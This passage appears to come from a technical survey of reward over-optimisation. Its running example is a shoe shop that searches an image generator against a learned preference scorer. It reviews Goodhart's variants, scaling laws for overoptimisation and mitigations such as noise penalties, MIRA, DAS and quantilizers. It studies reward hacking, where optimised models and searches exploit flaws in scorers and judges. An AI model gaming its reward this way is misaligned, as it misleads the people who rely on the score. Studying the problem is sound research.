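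The search can also leave the scorer's training data. Suppose the catalogue contains heels from 1 to 12 centimetres high, and the customer's past choices favour the higher ones. Those choices fit both a taste that rises steadily with height and one that peaks at 10 centimetres. Kang and colleagues' score is a weighted sum of fifty numbers computed from the image, so if increasing one of them raises the score, increasing it further always raises the score further, and the score never peaks at an ideal value. The network that computes the fifty numbers could make them level off for very high heels, but nothing in training would lead it to do so, because the data contains no such heels.

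A probable code can still produce an unfamiliar image. Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change to a diffusion model's noise can markedly change the image, even when the prompt stays the same. The distance the search has moved in the space of codes is therefore only a rough guide to how much the image has changed.

### Ordinary-looking images that score well for bad reasons

Suppose that the makers of better shoes also hire better photographers. Customers buy the shoes for their design, but a score trained on the sales also rewards the soft light and clean backgrounds in the photographs. A search can then raise the score by improving the light without improving the shoe. The resulting picture is plausible and resembles many in the catalogue. Tang and colleagues separate this kind of reward hacking, in which the scorer has a shortcut and the image is barely distinguishable from ordinary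 output, from the kind in which the image leaves the generator's usual range.

Without a generator, a search over pixels can exploit a scorer much more severely and produce the "fooling" images that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Such images exist partly because a picture has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in score. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and changing one by 1 would move the score up or down by 0.01 on average. Moving every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score then adds an average of only 0.0001 points per value, but about 4.9 points in total if the score keeps changing at the same rate. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the altered image should beat the original 99% of the time, although few people would notice any difference.

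A generator cannot produce most such changes. A small change to a code with 100 entries can move the image in at most 100 of 49,152 independent directions. If the pattern of pixel changes were random, only about 4.5% of its length, on average, would lie in directions the generator could produce. The starting noise of a diffusion model has many thousands of entries, so this limit gives much less protection there.

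The remaining directions change colour, shape, texture and lighting, and the scorer can overrate any of these changes. Over fifty updates with several scorers, Zhai and colleagues saw DNO's images drift towards oversaturated colours and lose detail. Each image differed only slightly from the one before, so there was no obvious point where the images became implausible.

Generators also produce flaws such as blotches and smeared edges, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that Kang and colleagues' search exploited these flaws. The scorer was trained only on pairs of real product photographs, so no comparison trained it to give smeared edges a lower score.

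In the published results, images from random codes scored about the same as random catalogue items, so the defects common to all of the generator's images do not raise the score by themselves. The search could still have found rarer defects that do. A direct test would be to retouch the defects in an optimised image, leave the design unchanged and score it again. If the score fell sharply, the defects had been raising it.

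Kang and colleagues' discriminator penalises images that look generated, but it is a neural network with errors of its own. The search raises the discriminator's output along with the preference score, so it may find images that the discriminator scores too highly.

### What a single score leaves out

A customer takes many things about a shoe for granted, such as that it fits and that the sole will stay on. Nearly all the shoes in a shop meet these requirements, and photographs don't show which ones fail to. Her choices among pictures therefore contain little information about fit, even though she would never buy shoes that hurt. More comparisons between pictures would make the scorer better at predicting which picture she prefers, but she would have to wear the shoes to report whether they are comfortable.

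The omission does little harm if a shoe's look can be improved without making anything else worse, but it becomes a problem when there is a trade-off. Suppose a designer can divide ten units of effort between style, s, and comfort, c. The customer's true preference is U = √s + √c, but the score depends only on style, so S = √s.

| Effort on style | Effort on comfort | Score S | True preference U |
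|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every step. True preference rises at first, because the original shoe was a bit dull, and then falls well below where it started. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a more general treatment by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which formalises the idea that leaving some aspects of people's preferences out of a goal can be catastrophic once a system uses its resources as well as possible. As long as some effort was being wasted, the designer could have made the shoe more stylish without making it less comfortable.

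Searching over pictures doesn't use up leather or a designer's time, so this kind of trade-off often appears only when somebody tries to make the shoe. Kumar and colleagues observe that a design tailored to one user may require a seller to abandon the existing product, which the seller's resources and machinery may not allow. The preference score contains no information about those resources or machinery.

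Pictures also involve trade-offs, because one thing can replace another. Anyone who asks for a picture of a fly assumes it will show one, but DNO's search lost the fly without lowering the aesthetic score.

The score also leaves out variety, which is a property of a set of images rather than of any single image. If a shop picks the three images with the highest total score, and repeats are allowed, it will show three copies of the top-scoring image. A customer would usually get more from three different shoes, even if two of them scored slightly lower. She may also have enough brown boots already, but her fifty taste numbers stay fixed during the search, so a new brown boot scores the same whether she owns none or has just bought her second pair.

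### The four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018, and later works such as *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them. In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims games the proxy.

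| Cause of a misleading score | Closest variant | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks reflect price, exposure or impulse | Causal | Impulse makes the label a measure of the wrong thing before any optimisation |
| Selection favours errors | Regressional | With heavy-tailed errors, the harm appears only at extreme scores |
| The search leaves the training data | Extremal | In the ring example, the score stays accurate and the generator fails |
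| An ordinary-looking image exploits a shortcut | Causal or extremal | It depends on whether the feature was common in the training data |
| The score omits something | Extremal | Variety belongs to a set of images, so no score for a single image can include it |

The soft light is a clear case of the causal variant. In the catalogue, good light went with good shoes, but adding light to a picture doesn't improve the shoe. The trade-off between style and comfort is extremal only in the sense that the catalogue's shoes were all reasonably comfortable, so among them a more stylish shoe was usually better.

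*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. A shop can estimate the size of ordinary errors by checking the scorer against purchases held back from training. It can't use the same check to measure errors on 25-centimetre heels, because nobody has had the chance to buy or refuse them.

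None of the five causes belongs to the adversarial variant. The search can use the same gradient that an attacker would use to make a fooling image, and the results may look similar, but the shop set the search's only objective and nobody gains from deceiving the scorer. This could change if sellers had access to the search. For example, a seller could use the method of Kumar and colleagues to move up the shop's ranking by altering only the product photographs, not the shoes.

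## What happens to true preference as the search is pushed harder?

As a search pushes harder, true preference often rises, levels off and then falls, while the score keeps rising. An invented example with a one-number code shows how a scorer with no visible fault can cause this. Suppose z behaves roughly like heel height, and the customer likes a little more of it but not a lot more:

U(z) = z − z²/2.

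The catalogue contains only shoes with codes from 0 to 0.6, and the shop fits a straight line to her choices among them:

S(z) = 0.7z.

Within the catalogue's range, S is never wrong by more than 0.045. She would choose the shoe at z = 0.3 over the one at z = 0 about 56.3% of the time, and S predicts 55.2%. The shop would need thousands of comparisons to detect the difference.

The gradient of S is 0.7 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.5 the search moves the code by 0.35 each time.

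| Step | z | Score S | True preference U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.735 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.980 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.225 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2.10 | 1.470 | −0.105 |

The search leaves the catalogue's range at step 2, but the shoe keeps improving until z = 1, just before step 3. By step 6 it is worse than the shoe the search began with. The score doesn't show this turning point, because it rises by the same 0.245 at every step. S implies a 68% chance that the customer would choose the sixth shoe over the third, but the true chance is 35%.

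### Measuring the curve with a model in place of people

Drawing this curve for a real system takes a great many human judgements, because people have to judge its outputs at every level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scorer in place of people. They worked with language models that answer written prompts. Their "gold" scorer, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised answers against a small scorer and recorded how the gold score changed. The gold score stands in for U, but the experimenters can measure it whenever they like.

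They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the small scorer rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of answers. The square root is a natural choice because shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so d is proportional to the shift.

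For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula. Let F be the fraction of random answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer n·F^(n−1) times as often as a single draw does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers, for which ln F averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result depends only on n, whatever the scorer measures. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold reward, R, counted from the original model's average:

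R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Their values differ between the two methods and between scorers. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67. The KL divergence there is about 2.78, which corresponds to n ≈ 43.

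| Answers drawn, n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With four draws, best-of-n achieves nearly three-quarters of the largest possible gain in true preference, and the gain disappears only at about 180,000 draws. Best-of-n optimises gently because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

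Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data.

Larger scorers gave higher gold rewards, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters rose. More training data also helped, although the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Making the language model larger mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

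If the small scorers' errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would always rise with the score, as it did in the earlier calculation for the best of 64 images. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data, such as very long answers when longer answers were always better in training. β declines as scorers get larger, which fits this explanation if larger scorers extrapolate better.

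### What later studies confirmed and revised

The reinforcement-learning curve also describes direct alignment, which trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula d(α − β ln d) fits the rate at which GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers to those in the dataset, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

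The effect of data, which had no clean formula in 2022, was the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the scorer learns from M comparisons, and the KL divergence may not exceed K. They prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

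where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles best-of-n. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. If data is the limit, pushing the search harder can't raise the gain above this ceiling. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 38% if every response were relevant.

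One experiment tested the effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, while one based on ln M explained 99.0%. The √(ln M) curve fit significantly better for the two larger scorers. The experiment is strong evidence of diminishing returns to data and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

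Accuracy on a fixed test also turned out to be a poor way to choose a scorer. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two scorers with the same error on held-out data would hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language models trained to judge which of two stories is better. Some gave only a verdict, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. The thinking judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, but story-writing models trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had been trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the result.

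The same experiment clearly shows over-optimisation. A writing model trained with a thinking judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would rate the earlier version's stories higher about 85% of the time. A model trained with an untrained judge of the same size finished at 542, higher than the model trained with the better judge.

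Raychev and colleagues also found that larger writing models can peak earlier. With a thinking judge, the largest peaked around training step 130, the next around 320, and the two smallest near the end, at about 460. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect, but they compared only two sizes and measured KL divergence instead of training steps.

### Images that please one scorer and not another

Image researchers have mostly looked for a fall in true preference by optimising for one scorer and tracking the scores from others. When Tang and colleagues used DNO to raise the aesthetic score, the images' HPSv2 and PickScore scores fell. When they added a penalty on improbable noise, the aesthetic score rose about as fast and the other two no longer fell. Two sets of images can therefore have the same aesthetic score but different scores on other measures, depending on how the search produced them.

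Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, turned this kind of check into a standard plot. They trained Stable Diffusion's weights to raise one scorer's rating and plotted an outside scorer's rating against it. They paired the aesthetic predictor with ImageReward, and tested HPSv2 and PickScore against each other. They treat a curve that falls, or rises only slowly, as a sign of over-optimisation. The horizontal axis shows the score being raised rather than the number of steps, so methods that work at different speeds can be compared fairly.

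On these plots, Zhang and colleagues' own method, TDPO-R, did better than two established ones. All three could reach an aesthetic score of about 7, but by then the images from the established methods had become similar in style, background and sunlight. When the researchers made one of the established methods update its weights 100 times per round instead of twice, its score rose faster but the outside score fell more. These experiments changed the generator itself, so they affected every later image, whereas a search over latent codes affects only the current image.

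Selection can produce a milder version of the problem even without gradients or changes to the generator. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) spent more computation at generation time by drawing more starting noises and keeping the best according to a scorer, which they call a verifier. They call the result of overfitting to the verifier's biases "verifier hacking".

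In one experiment, the generator drew objects of a requested class, and the verifier was a classifier that rated how clearly each image belonged to that class. More search made individual images easier to classify, but it also made them more alike until variety collapsed, a loss that a score for a single image does not measure.

In another experiment, the search for each of 200 text prompts had a budget equivalent to generating 96 complete images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the winning images out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality and two other criteria.

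| Verifier used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either aesthetic score or prompt match slightly lowered the other, but Gemini's overall grade rose in both cases. Ma and colleagues argue that the damage stays small because the generator is unchanged and every candidate is an image it would have produced anyway. The damage also depends on what the prompt specifies. On a benchmark that tests whether images show the right colours, shapes and textures, choosing by the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

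### How hard is a search pushing?

Gao and colleagues' curve can't show whether these image searches had passed the peak. The curve uses KL divergence, which compares two distributions, but a search for one customer's shoe ends with a single code. A distribution that always returns the same code has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, however ordinary the code is.

The shop could instead run the search from many random starts and compare the resulting distribution with the prior. For best-of-n, the formula above gives this comparison. For gradient ascent, the comparison requires knowing how much the search compresses or stretches each region of a space with thousands of dimensions. If many starts end at exactly the same peak, the result is again infinite.

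KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods, even where it is easy to compute. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. Changes unrelated to the score can add a lot of KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can add little and still alter the score greatly.

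The number of steps is a simple measure of how hard the search was pushed, but 50 small steps may move a code less than 5 large ones. Tang and colleagues' P(z) measures how unusual a single code would be as a random draw. In their usual setting, it splits the noise into pairs of numbers and checks whether the pairs average close to zero and have about the spread and correlation expected of independent draws. It repeats the check on 100 random reorderings and keeps the lowest probability. A code of 10,000 ones has an ordinary length, but its pairs average (1, 1) instead of roughly (0, 0). The probability of an average that far from zero is below 2e^(−2500).

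P(z) can still fail to reflect strong optimisation pressure, because a code can look random in these respects and yet have a score that random draws would very rarely reach. The aesthetic scores that Zhai and colleagues reported give a rough idea of how rarely. Their averages for the best of 30 and the best of 50 random draws both fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.33. On that distribution, DNO's average of 9.04 would be about 11 standard deviations above the mean, and random draws would reach it less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

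The real distribution may well have a fatter tail than that, so the number is only a rough guide, but no feasible number of random draws would come close to DNO's score. Ma and colleagues took the best of 96 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.6. Their reassuring grades are therefore weak evidence about a gradient search that runs for several minutes.

### Why a second scorer can mislead

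If the score being optimised rises while a second score falls, the search may have passed the point where people would stop liking the results. Alternatively, the two scores may diverge on these images for reasons that people don't care about. In Ma and colleagues' table, CLIPScore fell slightly while Gemini's overall grade improved, so a small fall in a second score can accompany a better image.

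A rising second score can be misleading too, because two scorers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Suppose each score is the true preference U plus an error, U and both errors are normal with a variance of 1, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. An image that scores 2 points above average on the first scorer is then expected to score 1.5 points above average on the second, but its expected true preference is only 1 point above average. If the errors were independent, the expected second score would also be 1 point above average, matching the expected true preference.

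A gold model has the same weakness, since it is also a scorer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but it was not trained on stories written to score well with a judge. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. People who read several of them would probably object to the repetition, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time. A different judge model, used to check the advantage of the verdict-only judges, chose their stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to an even split.

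### When no fall need occur

Limiting the range of the search can be enough to keep true preference from falling. In the invented example, U rises all the way to z = 1, and the tanh function that Kang and colleagues used keeps z below 1. With that limit, the shoe would keep improving however long the search ran, although S would still overstate the improvement. This depends on where the customer's taste peaks. If it had peaked at z = 0.5, the same limit would have let the search go well past the peak.

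A scorer that is properly cautious about unfamiliar outputs would also avoid the fall, at least on average. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the best scorer gives each response the average true reward that the evidence supports, and gives the overall average to a response with no evidence. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected score, so more optimisation may not help, but it can't make the expected result worse. The straight line in the example is overconfident. Many curves fit the customer's choices between 0 and 0.6, some of them bending sharply downwards, and a cautious scorer would average over them all. Weighting the curves correctly is difficult because, in practice, it requires already knowing a good deal about her taste.

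True preference also cannot fall if the scorer ranks outputs exactly as the customer would, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe against all optimisation only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward does. For a particular search, the scorer's ranking has to match the customer's only along the path the search takes.

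Many searches also end before true preference peaks. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training held a writing model to its starting point, using a verdict-only judge. The peak gold rating was 357 at the tightest setting and 1,122 at the loosest, so more freedom produced better-rated stories over that range. ReNO also appears to have stopped while true preference was still rising, since people usually preferred its results after 50 updates to unoptimised images. A shop that stops too soon therefore gives up improvements that its customer would have noticed.

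## Which limits on the search keep the results close to what people want?

Limiting the search can keep its results closer to what people want, but usually lowers their score. An engineer can restrict the noise the search uses, how far the image may move from the generator's ordinary output, the goal of the search, the scorer's confidence about unfamiliar images, or the length of the search. Tests support several of these limits, though most of the tests used automatic judges. No limit can correct a scorer trained on misleading purchases.

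### Keeping the noise ordinary

Kang and colleagues' tanh function restricts each entry of the code separately, and ReNO's penalty restricts the overall length of the noise. Tang and colleagues designed a stricter penalty for DNO. It uses the same checks as P(z), their measure of how unusual a code is. They divide the noise into m blocks of k numbers, usually pairs. M₁ is the length of the average block, and M₂ is the distance between the blocks' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. Both are close to zero for normal noise. Two standard inequalities limit the probability of deviations this large:

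p₁ = 2 exp(−mM₁²/2k),

p₂ = 2 exp(−m · max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}²/2),

where any value above 1 counts as 1. The search then maximises

S(G(z)) + γ × average of (log p₁ + log p₂),

where γ sets the weight of the penalty and the average covers many random reorderings of the noise. Normal noise is just as probable in any order, so it should pass the check in all of them.

Suppose a list of 10,000 numbers has exactly the right mean and covariance. The table shows the penalty for various changes to the list at γ = 1.

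| Change to the noise | log p₁ + log p₂ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Add 0.1 to every number | −24 |
| Multiply every number by 1.1 | −15 |
| Set every number to zero | −388 |
| Sort the numbers by size | 0 |

Adding 0.1 to every number in the noise only increases its length from 100 to about 100.5. ReNO's length penalty for that change would be 0.25, before multiplying by its weight of 0.01. The all-zero list gets a huge penalty because its variance is 0 instead of 1.

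The last row shows a weakness in the penalty. Sorted noise would never occur in practice, and the generator would probably turn it into a strange picture. But randomly reordering a sorted list produces an ordinary one, so the penalty can't detect the pattern. A search could in principle put ordinary numbers in a very unusual order without increasing the penalty.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty by rewarding brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. The penalty slowed the rise in score slightly, but two automatic ratings of how well the image matched the prompt stayed much higher than without it. Among images with almost the same score, the animal more often had the right colour if the search had used the penalty. Some of these images had a purely bright or dark background, which raises the score while still matching the prompt.

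The penalty made less difference with scorers trained on human judgements. Tang and colleagues designed it only for images outside the generator's usual range, not for ordinary-looking ones that exploit a shortcut. In Zhai and colleagues' comparisons, DNO used this penalty but still produced the high-scoring image that was meant to show a fly and didn't.

### Keeping the image close to ordinary output

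Zhai and colleagues argue that a limit on the noise is the wrong kind of limit, because a tiny change in the noise can lead to a very different image. Their proof uses a much simpler process than a diffusion model. Each step multiplies a number by θ and adds fresh normal noise with a standard deviation of σ:

x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t.

If θ is greater than 1 and there are many steps, the results from two starting numbers, z₁ and z₂, have a KL divergence of approximately

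(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)²/(2σ²).

With σ = 1 and starting numbers 0.1 apart, this is about 0.002 for θ = 1.2 and about 0.5 for θ = 10, so no single limit on distance works for every θ. For any fixed θ, however, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting numbers approach each other. The proof does not establish whether a tight enough limit on the noise would work for a given generator.

Their own method, MIRA, is meant to maximise

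S(G(z)) − β × KL(images from z ‖ images from z₀),

where z₀ is the noise before the search and β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is impractical to compute for a real generator, so MIRA uses a substitute. At each denoising step, the network estimates s_t, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. MIRA adds up the squared lengths of these estimates,

A(z) = Σ σ_t²‖s_t‖²,

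where σ_t is the amount of noise at step t, and uses β[A(z₀) − A(z)] as the penalty.

This penalty is a loose substitute for the KL divergence. In the published algorithm, the program computes A(z₀) once, from the original run, and treats it as a constant. The penalty therefore compares two totals, and two very different pictures could have the same total and incur no penalty. A picture with a larger total than the original earns a bonus, although a real KL divergence is never negative. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues also search over all the noise, which leaves no randomness in the image, so the real KL divergence would be zero for identical images and infinite otherwise. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the substitute needs further analysis.

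MIRA could still work in practice. Zhai and colleagues measured how far its images drifted from the generator's usual output, using their own substitute for KL divergence. MIRA's drift stayed near zero, while DNO's grew with every update. This is weak evidence, because MIRA was designed to keep this measure small. They also used CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images by comparing a neural network's representations of them. Compared with 900 ordinary images, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts, MIRA's images had a CMMD of 0.063 and DNO's had 0.281.

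However, MIRA's lower drift may mostly reflect a weaker search, since it raised the average aesthetic score by only 0.28, while DNO raised it by 3.68. A better test would stop DNO when it reached MIRA's score and compare the drift at that point.

Zhai and colleagues also found that DNO's score rose steeply when they gave the sampler more denoising steps, while MIRA's stayed almost flat. They call DNO's rise a hallmark of reward hacking. But each extra step gives DNO more noise to adjust, and a larger search could raise the score through real improvement as well as through reward hacking.

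The weight β also needs tuning for each scorer. Zhai and colleagues used values from 0.2 for the aesthetic predictor to 1 for brightness. When they rewarded darkness, a larger β led to lower scores but a closer match to the prompt. If β was too large, the search had little effect.

The volunteers preferred MIRA's images to those of DNO, which is also a gradient search. Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with methods that choose among candidate images, giving MIRA the same running time as each of them and using GPT-4o to judge the results. Best-of-50 chooses among finished images, while FK Steering, CoDe and DAS choose among images that are still partly noise.

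| Rival method | MIRA's wins, aesthetic score | MIRA's wins, darkness | MIRA's wins, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering | 57.78% | 75.56% | 73.33% |
| CoDe | 55.56% | 73.33% | 77.78% |
| Best-of-50 | 53.33% | 80.00% | 82.22% |
| DAS | 37.78% | 77.78% | 80.00% |

On the aesthetic score, MIRA won against best-of-50 on 24 of the 45 prompts (53.33%), which could easily happen by chance. In the main experiments, MIRA won 62% against best-of-50, but it took about five minutes per image while best-of-50 took under two. Against DAS, MIRA won on only 17 of the 45 prompts, though chance alone would produce a result that low about 7% of the time.

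MIRA did much better on darkness and brightness than selecting from fifty random draws. The generator rarely produces very dark or bright images, so fifty draws seldom include one, whereas a gradient can lead the search there. A shop that wants attractive shoes is probably closer to the aesthetic case, where selection did about as well as MIRA.

### Sampling instead of maximising

DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) does not look for the image with the highest score. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, draw images from a distribution that leans towards high scores:

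p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(S(x)/α)/Z,

where p₀ is the generator's usual distribution, α sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. HyperNoise aims at the same target, with α = 1.

The formula follows from a trade-off between a high average score and a small KL divergence from the generator's usual output. For any distribution p,

average S − α KL(p ‖ p₀) = α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p*).

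The term α log Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. The best choice of p is therefore p*.

One could also train the generator to approximate p*, but Kim and colleagues argue that this tends to lose variety. Training usually minimises KL(p ‖ p*), which barely penalises a generator for leaving out part of the target. If p* is half red shirts and half black shirts, a generator that draws only red ones has a divergence of just ln 2, or about 0.69. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also attributes over-optimisation to this tendency and to unreliable gradients from the scorer.

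DAS leaves the generator unchanged and develops several partly finished images, called particles, at the same time. Kim and colleagues describe the procedure at each denoising step in roughly this way:

1. The program proposes a slightly less noisy version of each image, using the score's gradient as a guide.
2. It guesses each finished image in a single jump and scores the guess.
3. It works out how likely the original generator would have been to make the proposed change.
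4. It combines the score and this likelihood into a weight, copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones.

DAS gives the score little weight at first, when the guesses are poor, and more as the images become clearer. This gradual increase, called tempering, lets DAS work with far fewer particles than the thousands the traditional method typically needs.

In a toy problem with several separate clusters of good points, DAS found all the clusters, whereas fine-tuned generators missed some and classifier guidance reached only low scores. With Stable Diffusion, Kim and colleagues report higher aesthetic scores and PickScores than with fine-tuning, without the usual drop in variety or in scores from other scorers. When they limited the number of queries to the scorer, DAS raised both the target score and the other scores by up to 20%. Higher scores from other scorers still do not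 establish that people would choose the images.

DAS is proven to sample from p* only as the number of particles grows without limit. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), such methods also need exact estimates of how good each partly finished image will turn out to be. The version that beat MIRA used eight particles and estimated each finished image in a single step, so its samples may not have followed p* closely.

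Several methods from 2026 keep the same target but reach it differently. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses approximate rejection sampling, which accepts or discards the generator's proposals with probabilities that depend on their expected reward. It doesn't need a gradient from the scorer. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies particles to both text and image diffusion models.

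Even exact sampling from p* is gentler than maximising only if α is large enough. If scores follow a normal distribution, sampling from p* raises their mean by the variance divided by α. In Zhai and colleagues' test, ordinary images had a mean aesthetic score of 5.37 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The mean would rise to about 6.5 with α = 0.1 and to about 9.0 with α = 0.03, which is almost as high as DNO reached by maximising.

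Heavy-tailed errors would cause a worse problem. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the generator is then changed so that 1% of its images score above 10,000. The average score rises by at least about 100, while the KL divergence from the original generator is only about 0.2. The other 99% of the images are the same as before, so average true preference hardly changes if the extreme scores are errors. With scores like these, Z is infinite and p* doesn't exist. A limit on the scores, such as the one that *Learnable Chernoff Baselines* assumes, makes Z finite but doesn't make the highest scores more accurate.

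### Limiting how much more likely an image can become

A quantilizer avoids this problem because an image with an absurdly high score is no more likely to be picked than any other image above a threshold. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed it in *Quantilizers* as a safer alternative to maximising. The shop would choose a fraction, q, and pick an image at random from those that score in the top q of the generator's ordinary output.

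Each image in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. For any cost that is never negative, whatever it measures,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under ordinary sampling.

Suppose the customer would hate one in a thousand of the generator's ordinary images. If the shop picks at random from the top 10% by score, she will hate at most 1% of the images she gets. If it picks from the top 1%, she could hate up to 10% of them, and if it picks from the top 0.1%, she could hate all of them. The shop can work out these limits without knowing which images she would hate or why the scorer overrates them.

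Unlike a gradient search, best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no image more than n times as likely as in a single draw. Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee reaches a higher average score than the quantilizer. For example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 2% and best-of-50 both make an image at most 50 times as likely. If aesthetic scores are normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation above, the quantilizer's average score is about 6.17 and best-of-50's is 6.11.

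The guarantee depends on the generator's ordinary output being acceptable. If the customer would hate a fifth of it, every image in the top 20% by score could be one she hates. The bound also limits only the harm and does not ensure an improvement, since the top 2% may contain nothing she would like more than an average image.

Patron and colleagues avoid maximising in a different way. Their system, REBECA, takes a user and a desired rating and generates an image that the user would be likely to give that rating. A small diffusion model produces a numerical description of the image, and Stable Diffusion turns the description into a picture. They trained the system on photographs that 210 people had rated from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as a like and excluding anyone with fewer than 100 likes.

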